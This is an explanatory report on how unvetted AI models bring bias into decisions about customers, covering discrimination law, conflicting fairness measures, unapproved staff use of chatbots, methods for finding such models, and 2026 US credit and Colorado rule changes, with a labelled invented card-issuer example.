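# Bias from unvetted AI models in decisions about customers: how it enters, how decisions are reviewed and contested, and how unfairness is found

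## Unvetted models, customer decisions and what counts as bias

Companies use AI models to help decide which applicants get a loan or a flat, what an insurer charges, and whether a customer gets money back. Some of these models are scoring formulas that a statistician fitted to past accounts. Others are language models, the kind behind chatbots, which developers train on large amounts of text to follow written instructions. Either kind can treat some groups of customers worse than others, and a company that never checked may not know.

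A model is unvetted if nobody independent of its builders and users has checked its accuracy, limits and bias for the purpose a company uses it for. A language model that its developer has put through months of general testing can still be unvetted for deciding refunds, because that testing did not measure whether it grants refunds evenly. US bank regulators take a similar view. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) warns that even a sound, accurate model carries high risk when a bank misapplies it, and advises fresh analysis when a bank extends a model beyond its original use. It says reviewers should have the expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to stay objective and enough standing to get it changed. The guidance does not cover generative AI, so applying these ideas to a language model is an extension, though a natural one.

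An unvetted model may be fair, but the company has no grounds for saying so until somebody checks.

### Which decisions, and how much influence

A customer-facing decision changes what a customer or applicant is offered, charged, refused or told. Credit, insurance and tenancy are familiar cases, and the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers all three, along with price terms so unfavorable that they effectively prevent someone from getting a covered service. It excludes fraud prevention, routine customer-service triage, and chatbots that are not intended for such decisions and whose terms of use forbid using them that way. It also doesn't list a shop's refund decisions. Decisions outside the bill can still hurt people. A fraud flag can freeze a customer's only card, and a chatbot that wrongly tells someone she has no right to a refund may end the matter just as a formal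 refusal would.

Models influence these decisions to three degrees. A model may make the decision itself, as when a payment system blocks a transaction with no person involved. It may recommend a decision, as when it marks an insurance claim "refuse" and a claims handler confirms the refusal. Or it may only summarise, reducing a customer's six-page letter to a paragraph that an employee reads before deciding.

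Lawmakers differ on whether summarising should count. The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *Guidance on Algorithmic Discrimination and the New Jersey Law Against Discrimination* (2025) covers any tool that automates "all or part" of a human decision. The Colorado General Assembly excludes a tool that people use solely to summarise or organise information for human review, provided it produces no score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the outcome. Summaries may not be neutral, which weakens the case for this exclusion. If a model leaves a hospital bill out of its summary of one customer's letter but includes it for another customer, the employee decides the two cases on different facts and has no way of noticing.

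### Forms of bias

Discrimination law protects groups of people who share certain characteristics, such as race, sex, age or disability. It recognizes two kinds of discrimination, both described in the New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *Disparate Impact Discrimination Rule Notice of Proposal* (2024). One of them, disparate treatment, means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic or a deliberate stand-in for it. A landlord commits it by instructing a screening model to demand a larger deposit from applicants of one religion. According to the law firm Littler, New Jersey also counts an employer's use of a tool that is discriminatory on its face as disparate treatment, whatever the employer intended.

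Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking rule burdens one protected group more than another without sufficient justification. The law firm Ogletree Deakins reports an example from the New Jersey guidance, in which a shop's facial recognition software wrongly flags customers in certain religious headwear as suspected shoplifters more often than other customers, although no one told it to look for headwear. Whether a customer can sue over disparate impact depends on the statute. US housing law allows it, but the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule from the federal consumer-finance regulator, states that the main credit-discrimination law does not.

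Deleting race, sex and other protected characteristics from the data does not prevent bias, because the remaining data can contain proxies, such as a postcode or a school, that partly reveal membership of a protected group. Names are proxies too. The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights describes a résumé-ranking tool that ranked equally qualified applicants differently according to the race and sex their names suggested. A customer's letter to a bank is full of proxies, and removing them all would leave too little of the letter to use.

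"Proxy" can also mean a stand-in for the thing a model is meant to predict, and this kind can do as much damage. The same guidance describes a 2019 study of a hospital tool that was supposed to find patients who needed extra care. Its builders trained it on insurance claims, without any field for race, to predict how much each patient would cost the following year. Seriously ill Black patients had spent less than equally ill white patients because they had worse access to care, so predicting spending led the tool to underestimate their need.

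Approval figures don't show bias in the quality of service. Suppose a lender's chatbot tells a fluent writer that she can apply for a fee waiver, but tells a customer who writes in halting English only the date his payment is due. He pays a fee that she avoids, yet the lender's records show no adverse decision because it never refused him anything. For disabled customers, poorer service can also be a separate legal violation. The New Jersey Office of the Attorney General lists failure to provide reasonable accommodations alongside disparate treatment and disparate impact.

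### Why equal approvals and equal errors conflict

Judging whether a model is biased against a group requires choosing what to compare, and the simplest choice is the approval rate. Dividing one group's approval rate by that of the most favoured group gives the approval ratio, also called the adverse impact ratio. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence of adverse impact. The rule came from US employment law, and *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes it as a general convention in fairness research.

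The other common choice is to compare how often the model makes mistakes in each group. A lender can refuse someone who would have repaid or approve someone who would not have. A model has equal error rates if each mistake is as frequent in one group as in the other. When the groups repay at different rates, no useful model can meet both standards, even though each sounds like a minimum requirement of fairness.

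Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, show this with a hypothetical bank that sorts 8,000 mortgage applications. Among the applicants, 2,000 of the 6,000 experienced workers (33%) and 200 of the 2,000 young workers (10%) would repay on time. The table gives the results of three possible models, counting every application that passes the sort as approved.

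| Model | Approved: experienced | Approved: young | Repayers refused (same in both groups) | Non-repayers approved: experienced | Non-repayers approved: young |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates | 43% | 34% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Equal approval rates | 30% | 30% | 30% | 10% | 26% |
| Both equal | 30% | 30% | 70% | 30% | 30% |

The last model meets every standard, but it is no better than choosing applicants at random, because it approves 30% of those who would repay and 30% of those who would not.

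The algebra is short. Let *p* be the share of a group that would repay, *t* the chance that the model approves a repayer, and *f* the chance that it approves a non-repayer. The group's approval rate is then *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*. If *t* and *f* are the same for both groups, which is what equal error rates mean, the difference between the two approval rates comes to

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) × (*t* − *f*).

The gap in approval rates is zero only if the groups repay at the same rate, or if the model approves repayers and non-repayers equally often. For the first model in the table, the gap is (0.33 − 0.10) × (0.7 − 0.3), or about nine percentage points (43% versus 34%). The approval ratio is 0.78, so a bank using this model would fail the four-fifths rule even though the model's error rates are the same for each group.

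*Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) states the same result. But the conflict is narrower than people sometimes suggest. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) points out that equal approval rates can coexist with equality in one of the two error rates. In the middle row, for example, the model refuses 30% of repayers in both groups, and only the other error rate differs. Bargh and colleagues call that outcome favouritism towards the young. One could object that a mortgage is a doubtful favour to somebody who cannot repay it, and a company choosing between these measures has to settle that kind of question about its own product.

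A third standard requires a given prediction to be right equally often for every group. It also conflicts with equal error rates when the groups differ. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) recounts how this result came out of a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending.

The available data often limit which fairness measure a company can use. To count errors, a lender must know who would have repaid, but it never finds out about the people it refused. Approval rates can be calculated without this information, which is why Bargh and colleagues find them in so many legal and professional frameworks. When the "correct" outcomes are earlier human decisions, as in hiring, the error rates reflect any bias in those decisions. Rebalancing the data until the groups look alike does not help either. *When Post-Processing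 Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites a 2026 study of hiring data by Sariola and colleagues in which rebalancing appeared to produce parity on the usual measures, while data from audit studies still showed an absolute disparity of about 10%.

### Risks besides group bias

A model can treat customers unfairly without favouring any group, because its results may be arbitrary. A language model can answer the same request differently on two occasions, or change its answer because a customer wrote "laid off" instead of "lost my job". Even if these variations affect everyone equally often, they still determine who pays without a defensible reason.

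Often no one can give a reason for a decision. The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights observes that how an automated tool works can be invisible and poorly understood, which makes it hard to tell whether the tool contributes to discrimination. A customer who asks for a reason then gets no real answer, and the company loses its best chance of catching a mistake.

Responsibility also becomes harder to assign, because the vendor who built the model, the manager who bought it and the employee who clicked "accept" can each blame the other two. The Federal Reserve notes that vendors may withhold the code, data or method, but holds that the bank must still manage the risk. New Jersey holds that a company may be liable for discrimination caused by a tool it did not develop.

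A flawed model can wrong far more customers than a careless clerk, because it repeats its error for every customer who fits the pattern. If several companies use the same model, a person it misjudges may have no other company to turn to. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) lists lending among the fields where such sharing, known as algorithmic monoculture, is increasingly common, partly because few organisations can afford to build their own systems. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions even when it is more accurate for any one organisation using it alone, because separate judgements together carry more information than one judgement repeated.

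Hedden and Raghavan (2026) make a good argument against this worry, at least about jobs, in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. They point out that if 100 candidates compete for 90 jobs, ten go without whether the employers share one algorithm or use 90. When employers share a ranking, the first firm hires the top candidate and the second hires the next. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when every outcome traces back to one ranking.

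The main argument may not carry over well to customers, because it assumes a fixed number of places. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if each firm hired everyone above a set score, a candidate would have better odds with many algorithms than with one, but they set the case aside because it would mean more jobs. Lenders often do use a set score. Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse one sound applicant in ten. If their errors are independent, all three will refuse one sound applicant in a thousand, but if they share a model, all three will refuse one in ten.

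### An invented card issuer

The following company and all its figures are invented. A card issuer receives 20,000 hardship requests a month from customers who have lost a job or fallen ill and want temporarily lower payments. Group A submits 14,000 of these requests and group B submits 6,000, and the two groups differ in a protected characteristic. A language model that nobody has tested for the task reads each request and recommends "grant" or "refuse". Staff make the final decisions and accept 95% of the recommendations.

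| | Requests | Granted | Refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 14,000 | 9,800 | 4,200 | 70% |
| Group B | 6,000 | 3,780 | 2,220 | 63% |

Group B had 2,220 refusals a month, 420 more than it would have had at group A's rate. The approval ratio is 63/70, or 0.90, which is well above four-fifths, so an issuer that checked only that rule would find nothing to investigate. But with this many requests, chance does not plausibly explain a seven-point gap.

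The gap alone does not show its cause. The model may mark customers in group B down for how they write or for their postcodes. Group B's requests may also differ in something that properly matters, such as how much income the customer has lost. Ferrara stresses that a simple comparison of rates cannot separate unjustified bias from the effect of legitimate factors. Staff may also be responsible. They overturn 5% of recommendations, or 1,000 a month, which is more than enough to create a difference of 420. Their reversals could also be hiding a larger gap in the model's recommendations. On these figures, the model might have recommended relief for as few as 46% of group B or as many as 80%, depending on which recommendations staff reversed.

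## How unvetted models enter customer decisions and how to find them

Most large companies check software before they use it. Purchasing staff look at the price, security staff ask where the data goes, and a bank may also have a team that tests scoring models. A model that affects customers can be used without any of these checks, or can pass them all without anyone asking whether it treats some groups of customers worse than others.

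### Routes into a decision

Unvetted models enter customer decisions most directly through a web browser, when an employee with a backlog pastes a customer's letter into a public chatbot and asks for a summary, a reply or an opinion on the claim. Nobody checks the chatbot first, because it is free and needs no installation, so neither purchasing nor security is told. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) uses the common term "shadow AI" for AI that staff use outside their organisation's approved arrangements. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Dutch data protection authority reports that employees use chatbots on their own initiative and that many businesses still have no policy on them.

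An unusually well-documented case comes from a public agency. *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), by OVIC, the privacy regulator of the Australian state of Victoria, describes a worker who used ChatGPT to draft a court report on whether a young child needed protection. The report said that the father had used a child's doll for sexual purposes, but later counted the same doll among the "age-appropriate toys" that showed the parents' care. The worker's manager reviewed the report and signed it off. About a week later, a department lawyer reading it on the day of a hearing noticed the strange language. The mistake didn't change the court's decision, but the manager should have caught it. The department had general policies on technology and privacy but no rules about when staff could use a chatbot.

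Unvetted models also enter when suppliers add AI to software that a company already has. *Much greater openness and collaboration within government on GenAI*, from the Dutch research institute TNO, reports that government organisations increasingly say existing IT vendors are "now suddenly offering AI functionality". The company reviewed the software when it bought it, perhaps years before it contained a language model. A new feature needs no new purchase, so it doesn't prompt a new review. For example, an administrator might tick a box that gives the complaints team AI-suggested replies the next day.

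A developer can also download an open model, one whose files anybody may copy, and run it on the company's own server. The lawyers then have no supplier contract to read, and no customer data leaves the company, which removes the usual security objection. The developer will test whether the program runs and returns answers in the right format, but may mistake the model's published benchmark scores for a test of the company's own use. Trials add to the problem, because a prototype that handles fifty cases a week can end up handling all of them without anyone deciding that the trial is over.

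When a company reuses an old score, it can have a thorough test report for a score that was never tested for its new use. Suppose the risk team has carefully tested a score that predicts which overdue customers will pay after a reminder call. The collections department then uses the score to decide who needs lower payments. A customer who pays after a call may be skipping meals to do it, so the score is a poor measure of need, much as spending was a poor measure of illness in the hospital tool. Nobody tests the score again because a test report is already on file.

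A supplier may replace the model behind a service that the company has properly approved. Many suppliers let developers request a model either by a dated version, which stays the same, or by a general name that always leads to the newest one. A developer who chooses the general name gets every improvement automatically. The company's test results then describe a model it no longer uses, and it can't repeat the tests if it doesn't know that anything has changed. (Regular checks of outcomes may reveal the change later.)

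The last route is the easiest to defend at the time. A company approves a tool that summarises customers' letters "for information" because it makes no recommendations. Then the workload grows, and staff stop opening the letters and base their decisions on the summaries. Companies review changes to software, so no review catches this change in how staff use the tool.

### Surveys of unapproved use

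The main surveys cover whether workers use AI, who supplied it and what they do with its output, but not how often unvetted models influence decisions about customers. The answers give a fair idea of how common the browser route could be, but almost no information about the other routes.

The largest survey is the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025). It covered more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). Among employees who used AI at work, 70% used free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer; some used both. About 48% had put company information, such as financial, sales or customer data, into a public tool, and 57% had concealed their use of AI or presented its work as their own.

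Two-thirds (66%) had relied on AI output without evaluating it, including 24% who had done so only rarely. The other 42% had done so at least sometimes, which is still a lot if the output concerns a customer's claim.

Workers who said their employer had banned generative AI were the most likely to upload company data or copyrighted material to public tools. 67% had done so, compared with 33% where there was no policy. The researchers suggest that outright bans may be ineffective. The cause could also run the other way, since a company may introduce a ban after discovering what its staff have been uploading. Either way, a ban doesn't show that staff aren't uploading this material.

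Employers often know little about the tools their staff use. *Low Barriers, High Stakes* (Arntz, Baum and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of about 9,800 employees in Germany, conducted between July and December 2024 and weighted to represent the workforce. It found that 64% used AI at work at least occasionally, but only about a third of these users said their employer had introduced their main tool. The other users were not necessarily breaking a rule, since some employers may have known and not minded.

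Euro Security's *Shadow AI increasingly popular among employees* (2025) reports that, of 604 German companies surveyed by the industry association Bitkom, 8% said private AI use was widespread, 17% said it occurred in isolated cases, and another 17% suspected it but weren't sure. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which draws on a US Census Bureau survey of firms from November 2025 to January 2026, also found workers using AI in some firms that had not formally adopted it.

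Epoch AI's more recent *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports a July 2026 survey of 1,106 employed US adults. Workers used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits, including 6% with no changes. The match with the Melbourne figure is a coincidence, since that figure is a share of people rather than outputs. Light editing also doesn't necessarily mean light checking, because an employee might leave a good summary unchanged after comparing it with the original letter or without ever opening the letter.

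In March 2026, 31% of US workers had used AI on the job to interpret, translate or summarise information, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026). CBS News reports from the same data that 12% had used it for customer support. Statistics Canada's *Workplace artificial intelligence use* (2026) found that generative AI use at work rose from 17% of workers in September 2024 to 30% in July 2025. Three industry groups together had a quarter of the workers but half of the users. One of them was finance, insurance and real estate, where many of the customer decisions covered in this report are made.

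*UK finance staff use generative AI daily, survey finds* (Bacudo, 2026) reports the most specific figure, which comes from a survey by Smarsh, a technology supplier. The 2,000 British finance and insurance workers surveyed said that AI was used in 49% of call notes and summaries. Smarsh has a commercial interest in concern about AI use, so the figure is a poor estimate of how many notes a model writes, though it is still a good reason to check them. The survey, as reported, does not cover whether the notes went on to affect customers' cases or whether anyone had tested the tools for that purpose, which a company can learn about itself only by searching.

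### Tracing decisions back to their inputs

A search for unvetted models works better when it starts from customer decisions than from a list of AI tools, which will mostly lead to tools that people already think of as AI. The company lists every customer-facing decision, including those not listed as decisions in any manual, such as whose complaint staff answer first. For each decision, it takes perhaps twenty recent cases and traces every piece of information the decision-maker had back to its source. If a clerk refused a refund because a note said "customer changed her mind", the company finds out who or what wrote the note. The trace stops only when it reaches the customer's own words, a record of an event or a person's own judgement. The company records every model it finds along the way, however minor its part.

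Tracing misses tools that leave no mark in the case file. When an employee pastes in a chatbot's summary, for example, it looks like her own note. A small sample can also miss a tool that only one team uses, so the sample should include cases from every team. The company therefore also needs evidence from outside the case files.

Purchase records, including small charges on staff credit cards, show which tools the company pays for. They don't show free chatbots, downloaded models or new features in old software. Release notes, which list the changes in each version, help with finding those features. They also show model updates, but only those the supplier chooses to announce, so it is worth asking every supplier in writing which functions use a model, which version they use and what testing the supplier did. Engineers can search the company's servers for downloaded models and its code for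 calls to outside AI services, but that search won't find a script on somebody's laptop. *Detecting Shadow AI* presents an open detector for unapproved AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) on company computers.

Network logs show who visits AI websites but may reveal little else. In the Victorian case, the child protection worker's department checked its logs for July to December 2023 after the court report came to light. Nearly 900 employees, almost 13% of the workforce, had opened the ChatGPT website on a department device. The logs did not record their prompts or ChatGPT's answers, so the department could not tell whether someone had translated a phrase or assessed a child's safety. Such logs also miss use on personal phones, and they may not reveal an AI feature inside existing software, because its traffic goes to a supplier the company already uses.

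The department's chief information officer then emailed the nearly 900 employees to ask for examples of "constructive and safe use" of ChatGPT, and ten replied. The wording probably didn't help, since it gave anyone with a risky example a reason to stay silent. OVIC concluded that the department did not know the nature or extent of its staff's ChatGPT use.

Interviews revealed more, although none of the worker's colleagues admitted to using ChatGPT themselves. They said the team had known about the worker's use of it for three or four months, and that the worker had shown others how to do it. This suggests asking how the work gets done before asking about a person's own use of tools. "Show me how your team gets through forty of these a day" is easier to answer honestly than "Have you used an unapproved tool?"

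Staff also need a reason to answer. The company can promise in writing not to punish past use that they disclose by a certain date, and it can keep their answers from their line managers. Offering an approved tool for the same job also helps, because otherwise people who answer honestly lose the tool that lets them finish on time. Interviews will still miss employees who have left, those who don't trust the promise, and those who don't know that the "smart notes" in their software come from a language model.

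Reading old files for signs of machine writing is the weakest method, though sometimes it is the only one left. Senior staff in Victoria reviewed 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled over a year and found 100 with signs of ChatGPT use, such as American spelling, overly positive descriptions and factual errors. They often could not tell whether a bad passage came from ChatGPT or from poor practice in the unit, and they sometimes disagreed with each other. A company should not discipline anyone on such evidence, but it can use the evidence to choose which old cases to re-examine.

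### What to record about each model

The search should produce an inventory of the models in use, detailed enough for somebody to test them and, if necessary, trace the customers they affected. US bank guidance describes such inventories, and a settlement with Massachusetts required the student lender Earnest to have one.

Each entry needs a named owner, because if the owner is just "the business", nobody is responsible when the tool fails. It should give the exact version of the model or state that the supplier will not disclose it. It should record both the purpose the company approved and what staff actually use the tool for, since the summary route arises when the two differ. It should also list the data the model receives and every decision its output reaches.

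Dates of use are easy to neglect and hard to reconstruct. If a test in November finds that a model treats one group badly, the company needs to know whether it began using the model in March or September to identify whose cases to reopen. The entry ends with test results, including the version and purpose that each test covered. If nobody tested the model, it is useful to record "None", because a blank could also mean that somebody forgot to file the report.

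### Ranking what the search finds

A search may turn up dozens of models, and the company can't test them all at once. The order of testing should depend on how badly a wrong decision hurts a customer, how many customers the model affects, how far it determines the outcome and how hard the damage is to undo. A simple method is to score each model from 1 to 3 on each factor and multiply the scores. The cut-offs below are examples, and a company would set its own.

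| Score | Severity | Customers a month | Influence | Difficulty of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inconvenience or a missed discount | Under 5,000 | Staff weigh it with other evidence | A correction restores the customer's position |
| 2 | Lost money or a spell without a card | 5,000 to 25,000 | Staff usually rely on it | A correction repairs part of the damage |
| 3 | Risk to housing, essentials or credit record | Over 25,000 | No person takes part | The harm lasts, or no record shows where the errors are |

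Suppose the invented card issuer finds four tools. The first is the language model that recommends whether to grant each of the issuer's 20,000 monthly hardship requests. The second is a fraud score that automatically blocks 9,000 cards a month and that its supplier updated without notice. The third is an old marketing score that the issuer reuses to choose which of 200,000 customers see an offer of a lower interest rate. The fourth is a feature in the issuer's correspondence software that summarises 50,000 customer letters a month. These figures are also invented.

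| Tool at the invented issuer | Severity | Customers | Influence | Reversal | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardship model | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 24 |
| Fraud score | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| Reused marketing score | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Summariser, as first scored | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Summariser, after tracing and interviews | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 54 |

The hardship model scores 3 for severity because a refusal can leave someone unable to pay the rent. The issuer can reopen a refused request and return the late fees, but it can't undo an eviction, so reversal scores 2. With the fraud score, a card is blocked without anyone reviewing the decision, but the customer notices immediately and can get the card working again the same day by phone. The marketing score affects by far the most people, and each of them loses a discount that the issuer could repay later, using its stored scores to work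 out who is owed.

The summariser ranks last at first because it doesn't refuse anyone and its supplier describes it as a reading aid. The issuer then traces some hardship cases backwards, talks to staff, and finds that the employees who check the hardship model's recommendations usually read only the summary, although the model itself uses the original letters. The software also deletes each summary when the case closes, so if the summariser tends to leave out medical bills, nobody can tell which refusals resulted. The summariser moves to the top of the list when the issuer scores it by the decisions it feeds. It would stay there even if staff rely on it less than the interviews suggested, because the product of its scores would still be 27 with an influence score of 1.

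The multiplication is crude, so a product of 54 does not mean that the summariser is more than twice as dangerous as the hardship model. It can also rank a tool too low when the tool seriously harms a small number of customers. A tool that wrongly closes the accounts of a few hundred customers might score 3 for severity, 1 for customers, 1 for influence and 2 for reversal. Its product of 6 would put it behind the marketing score, which only withholds discounts. A safer rule is to rank tools by severity first and use the product to order those with the same severity score. This rule does not change the order of the four tools.

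Finding the summariser also changes what the issuer must test. Staff reverse 5% of the hardship model's recommendations, but those reversals are not the independent check they seemed to be if the employees making them see only what the summariser kept. In that case, the issuer has to test the two tools together. In the meantime, it can tell staff to go back to reading the original letters, though this takes time.

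## Which checks the law requires

US federal law has no general rule requiring companies to test a model for bias before using it on customers. Discrimination law holds companies responsible for certain results but mostly lets them decide how to avoid those results. Bank and insurance supervisors publish expectations about checking models, and a few states and the European Union impose their own requirements. Several of these rules changed in 2026, and most of the changes reduce or delay what companies are expected to do.

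### Model checks at US banks

For fifteen years, US banks checked their models under guidance called SR 11-7. In April 2026, the three federal bank regulators replaced it with revised guidance, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2. The new guidance keeps the idea of "effective challenge", the independent expert criticism described earlier.

Much of this work happens in validation. Validators examine how the builders designed the model and chose its data, then compare its outputs with what later happened. For a score that predicts missed payments, they check whether the customers it rated as risky missed more payments than others. Monitoring continues after launch because customers and products change.

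A bank can do all of this without comparing groups of customers. The guidance defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". A score can predict missed payments well overall and still underrate one group, so a bank that wants validation to catch bias has to add a comparison between groups.

Validation generally comes before a model's first use, but the guidance allows earlier use when a business need is urgent. The bank should then pay more attention to the model's limitations, explain them to the people who rely on it, and add controls such as a cap on its use or closer monitoring. For example, if a large employer closes and a bank's hardship requests triple in a week, the bank could use an unvalidated score to approve requests but send every proposed refusal to a person. It would also be wise to set an end date for this arrangement.

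SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI because the regulators consider both too new and fast-changing. A footnote leaves banks to choose controls for these tools under their own risk-management practices. Banks therefore get pages of advice on validating a conventional fraud score but almost none on validating a language model that reads hardship letters. The OCC, which regulates national banks, promised in its April bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) that a request for information on banks' use of AI would come "in the near future". The agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December.

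The guidance isn't binding either. Non-compliance alone "will not result in supervisory criticism", but regulators can still act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. For example, they could act if a bank broke the law because of a model it hadn't validated. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It doesn't cover lenders that are not banks.

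### Credit discrimination after July 2026

The main US law against credit discrimination is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and Regulation B sets out how lenders must follow it. For almost fifty years, Regulation B recognised disparate impact through what it called the "effects test". A lender could defend a practice that failed the test only by showing a legitimate business need that could not reasonably be met in a less harmful way. A lender with a large gap in approval rates between groups therefore had a legal reason to find the cause and to look for a fairer model that worked equally well.

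The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the test, effective 21 July 2026. Neutral criteria now break the federal credit law only if a lender designed or applied them as proxies, intending to advantage or disadvantage a group. A language model that marks customers down for halting English is unlikely to meet this condition, because nobody intended to penalise them. It would meet the condition if the lender discovered the pattern and kept the model because of it, but probably not if the lender kept the model for other reasons.

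*CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an article from the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, describes and criticizes the bureau's reasoning. The bureau mainly argued that the statute's wording does not support the effects test. It called the need to match that wording "paramount" and gave less weight to people's reliance on the old interpretation. The change also carries out an April 2025 executive order directing agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their rules and enforcement.

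NCLC replies that Congress modelled the credit law on *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 case in which the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in employment, and that a Senate report from the time says so. Administrations of both parties then read the law as allowing such claims for decades, and Congress amended it several times without objecting.

The two sides disagree mainly about how much the credit law's wording should count. In 2015 the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under housing law. It reasoned that a discrimination statute covers such claims when its text refers to the consequences of actions, not just the actors' mindset, and when that reading fits the statute's purpose. NCLC relies on this case, but the bureau's best argument also comes from it. Employment law forbids practices that "otherwise adversely affect" workers, and housing law forbids making a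 home "otherwise" unavailable, but the credit law has no such phrase and forbids discrimination "on the basis of" listed characteristics. NCLC answers that the Court dealt with those same words in *Griggs*. The history favours the bureau's opponents, but the text is closer to the bureau's position than they acknowledge.

The National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil-rights organisation, has asked a federal court in Washington to strike the rule down. It argues that parts of the rule contradict the statute, that the bureau allowed only 32 days for comments and answered them inadequately, and that the bureau's acting director had no authority to issue the rule. The bureau received more than 60,000 comments. In its suit, the Alliance does not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds.

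Judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute, so a court hearing an ordinary credit case could also reject the bureau's view. The credit law gives some protection to a lender that relied in good faith on an official regulation, even if a court later overturns it. That protection does not cover claims under other laws, several of which still recognise disparate impact.

Housing law allows disparate-impact claims, and it covers mortgages, home-equity loans and home-improvement loans. The federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate-impact regulation, but a repeal would not abolish these claims, because the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling interpreted the statute itself.

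For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, customers have to rely on state law. NCLC names California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as states with strong statutes. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders in writing that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful there. A national lender usually uses the same model in every state, so it still has good reason to compare approval rates by group.

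The bureau also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit. The ban used to cover "acts or practices", which could include choosing who sees an advertisement, but now covers only statements and images. This makes it harder to challenge a score used to decide which customers see an offer of a lower interest rate.

### Colorado from January 2027

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, run risk-management programmes and carry out impact assessments. In May 2026, before the act took effect, the legislature replaced it with Senate Bill 26-189. The new law leaves out all three requirements, as the law firm Davis Polk notes.

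Most of the remaining duties are about information. For decisions made on or after 1 January 2027, a company must tell customers that it uses a covered tool and keep records for three years. It must also offer customers who receive an adverse decision an explanation, a way to correct their data and, where commercially reasonable, a human review.

Developers must tell their business customers about a tool's "known limitations", including known risks. A developer that never tested for bias may have no known bias to report. The Colorado Department of Law (the attorney general's office) asked in its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) whether developers should have to disclose their tests, or state that they did none. That statement would warn buyers that a model is unvetted.

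Discrimination remains unlawful under Colorado's existing statutes, and the state's General Assembly made clear that using an automated tool is no defence. Courts are to divide fault between the tool's developer and the company using it. The developer is liable only if the company used the tool in a way the developer intended, advertised or contracted for, so a company that uses an old score for a new purpose may be solely liable for the results. A contract cannot make one party pay for the other's discrimination, except that a developer may protect itself by contract against uses it did not intend.

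#### What counts as material influence

The new duties apply only to tools that "materially influence" a decision. The output must be more than a trivial ("de minimis") factor and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking the customer or recommending an answer.

The Department of Law considered two definitions of a trivial factor. The stricter one would have excused an output only if its effect was "trifling, trivial, or incidental". The looser one excuses any output that was not a substantial factor, which may be the case when other, independent information played a significantly larger role. The department chose the looser definition in its revised draft of 6 October, according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce.

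Under both versions, a tool was presumed to have influenced a decision if it produced a score or recommendation about the customer, the decision-maker saw it, and the decision agreed with it. The company could rebut this presumption by showing that someone with the necessary knowledge and authority independently reviewed substantial other information that supported the outcome.

Crenshaw objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, since a careful reviewer will often agree with an accurate tool. That's true, but only the company has records of how its staff reached their decisions, and a reviewer who examined the file can leave a note saying so. Without the presumption, a customer would have to prove what an employee was thinking.

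The law excludes tools that only summarise, provided they make no inference that materially influences the outcome. The August draft counted an opinion or characterisation as an inference, so a tool that summarises a fact, such as "The customer lost her job in May", may be covered if it also writes "The customer seems unlikely to recover financially".

A summary that leaves something out is harder to deal with. Under the looser definition, a company rebuts the presumption by pointing to substantial information "other than the ADMT output" (ADMT means the automated decision tool). An excluded summariser is not an ADMT. Read literally, this means that an employee who accepts one model's recommendation after reading another model's summary has consulted independent information. Under the stricter definition, which the department did not choose, it would have mattered whether the employee saw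 the primary evidence. A court might well reject this literal reading, so a careful company would not rely on it.

#### Rules, enforcement and the xAI lawsuit

The attorney general must adopt rules by 1 January 2027. The department held its hearing on 26 October and does not appear to have issued final rules by early December. The statute's effective-date clause does not make the law's start depend on the rules, although Davis Polk describes it as conditional on the attorney general finishing them in time. Companies should therefore plan for the law to take effect on 1 January.

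Companies may not face penalties straight away. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and until 2030 a company generally gets 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed, unless it acted knowingly or repeatedly. Crenshaw reports that the attorney general has promised to concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations", and complains, reasonably, that the promise is not binding. The Chamber wants another twelve months, while the privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organisations asked for stronger rules.

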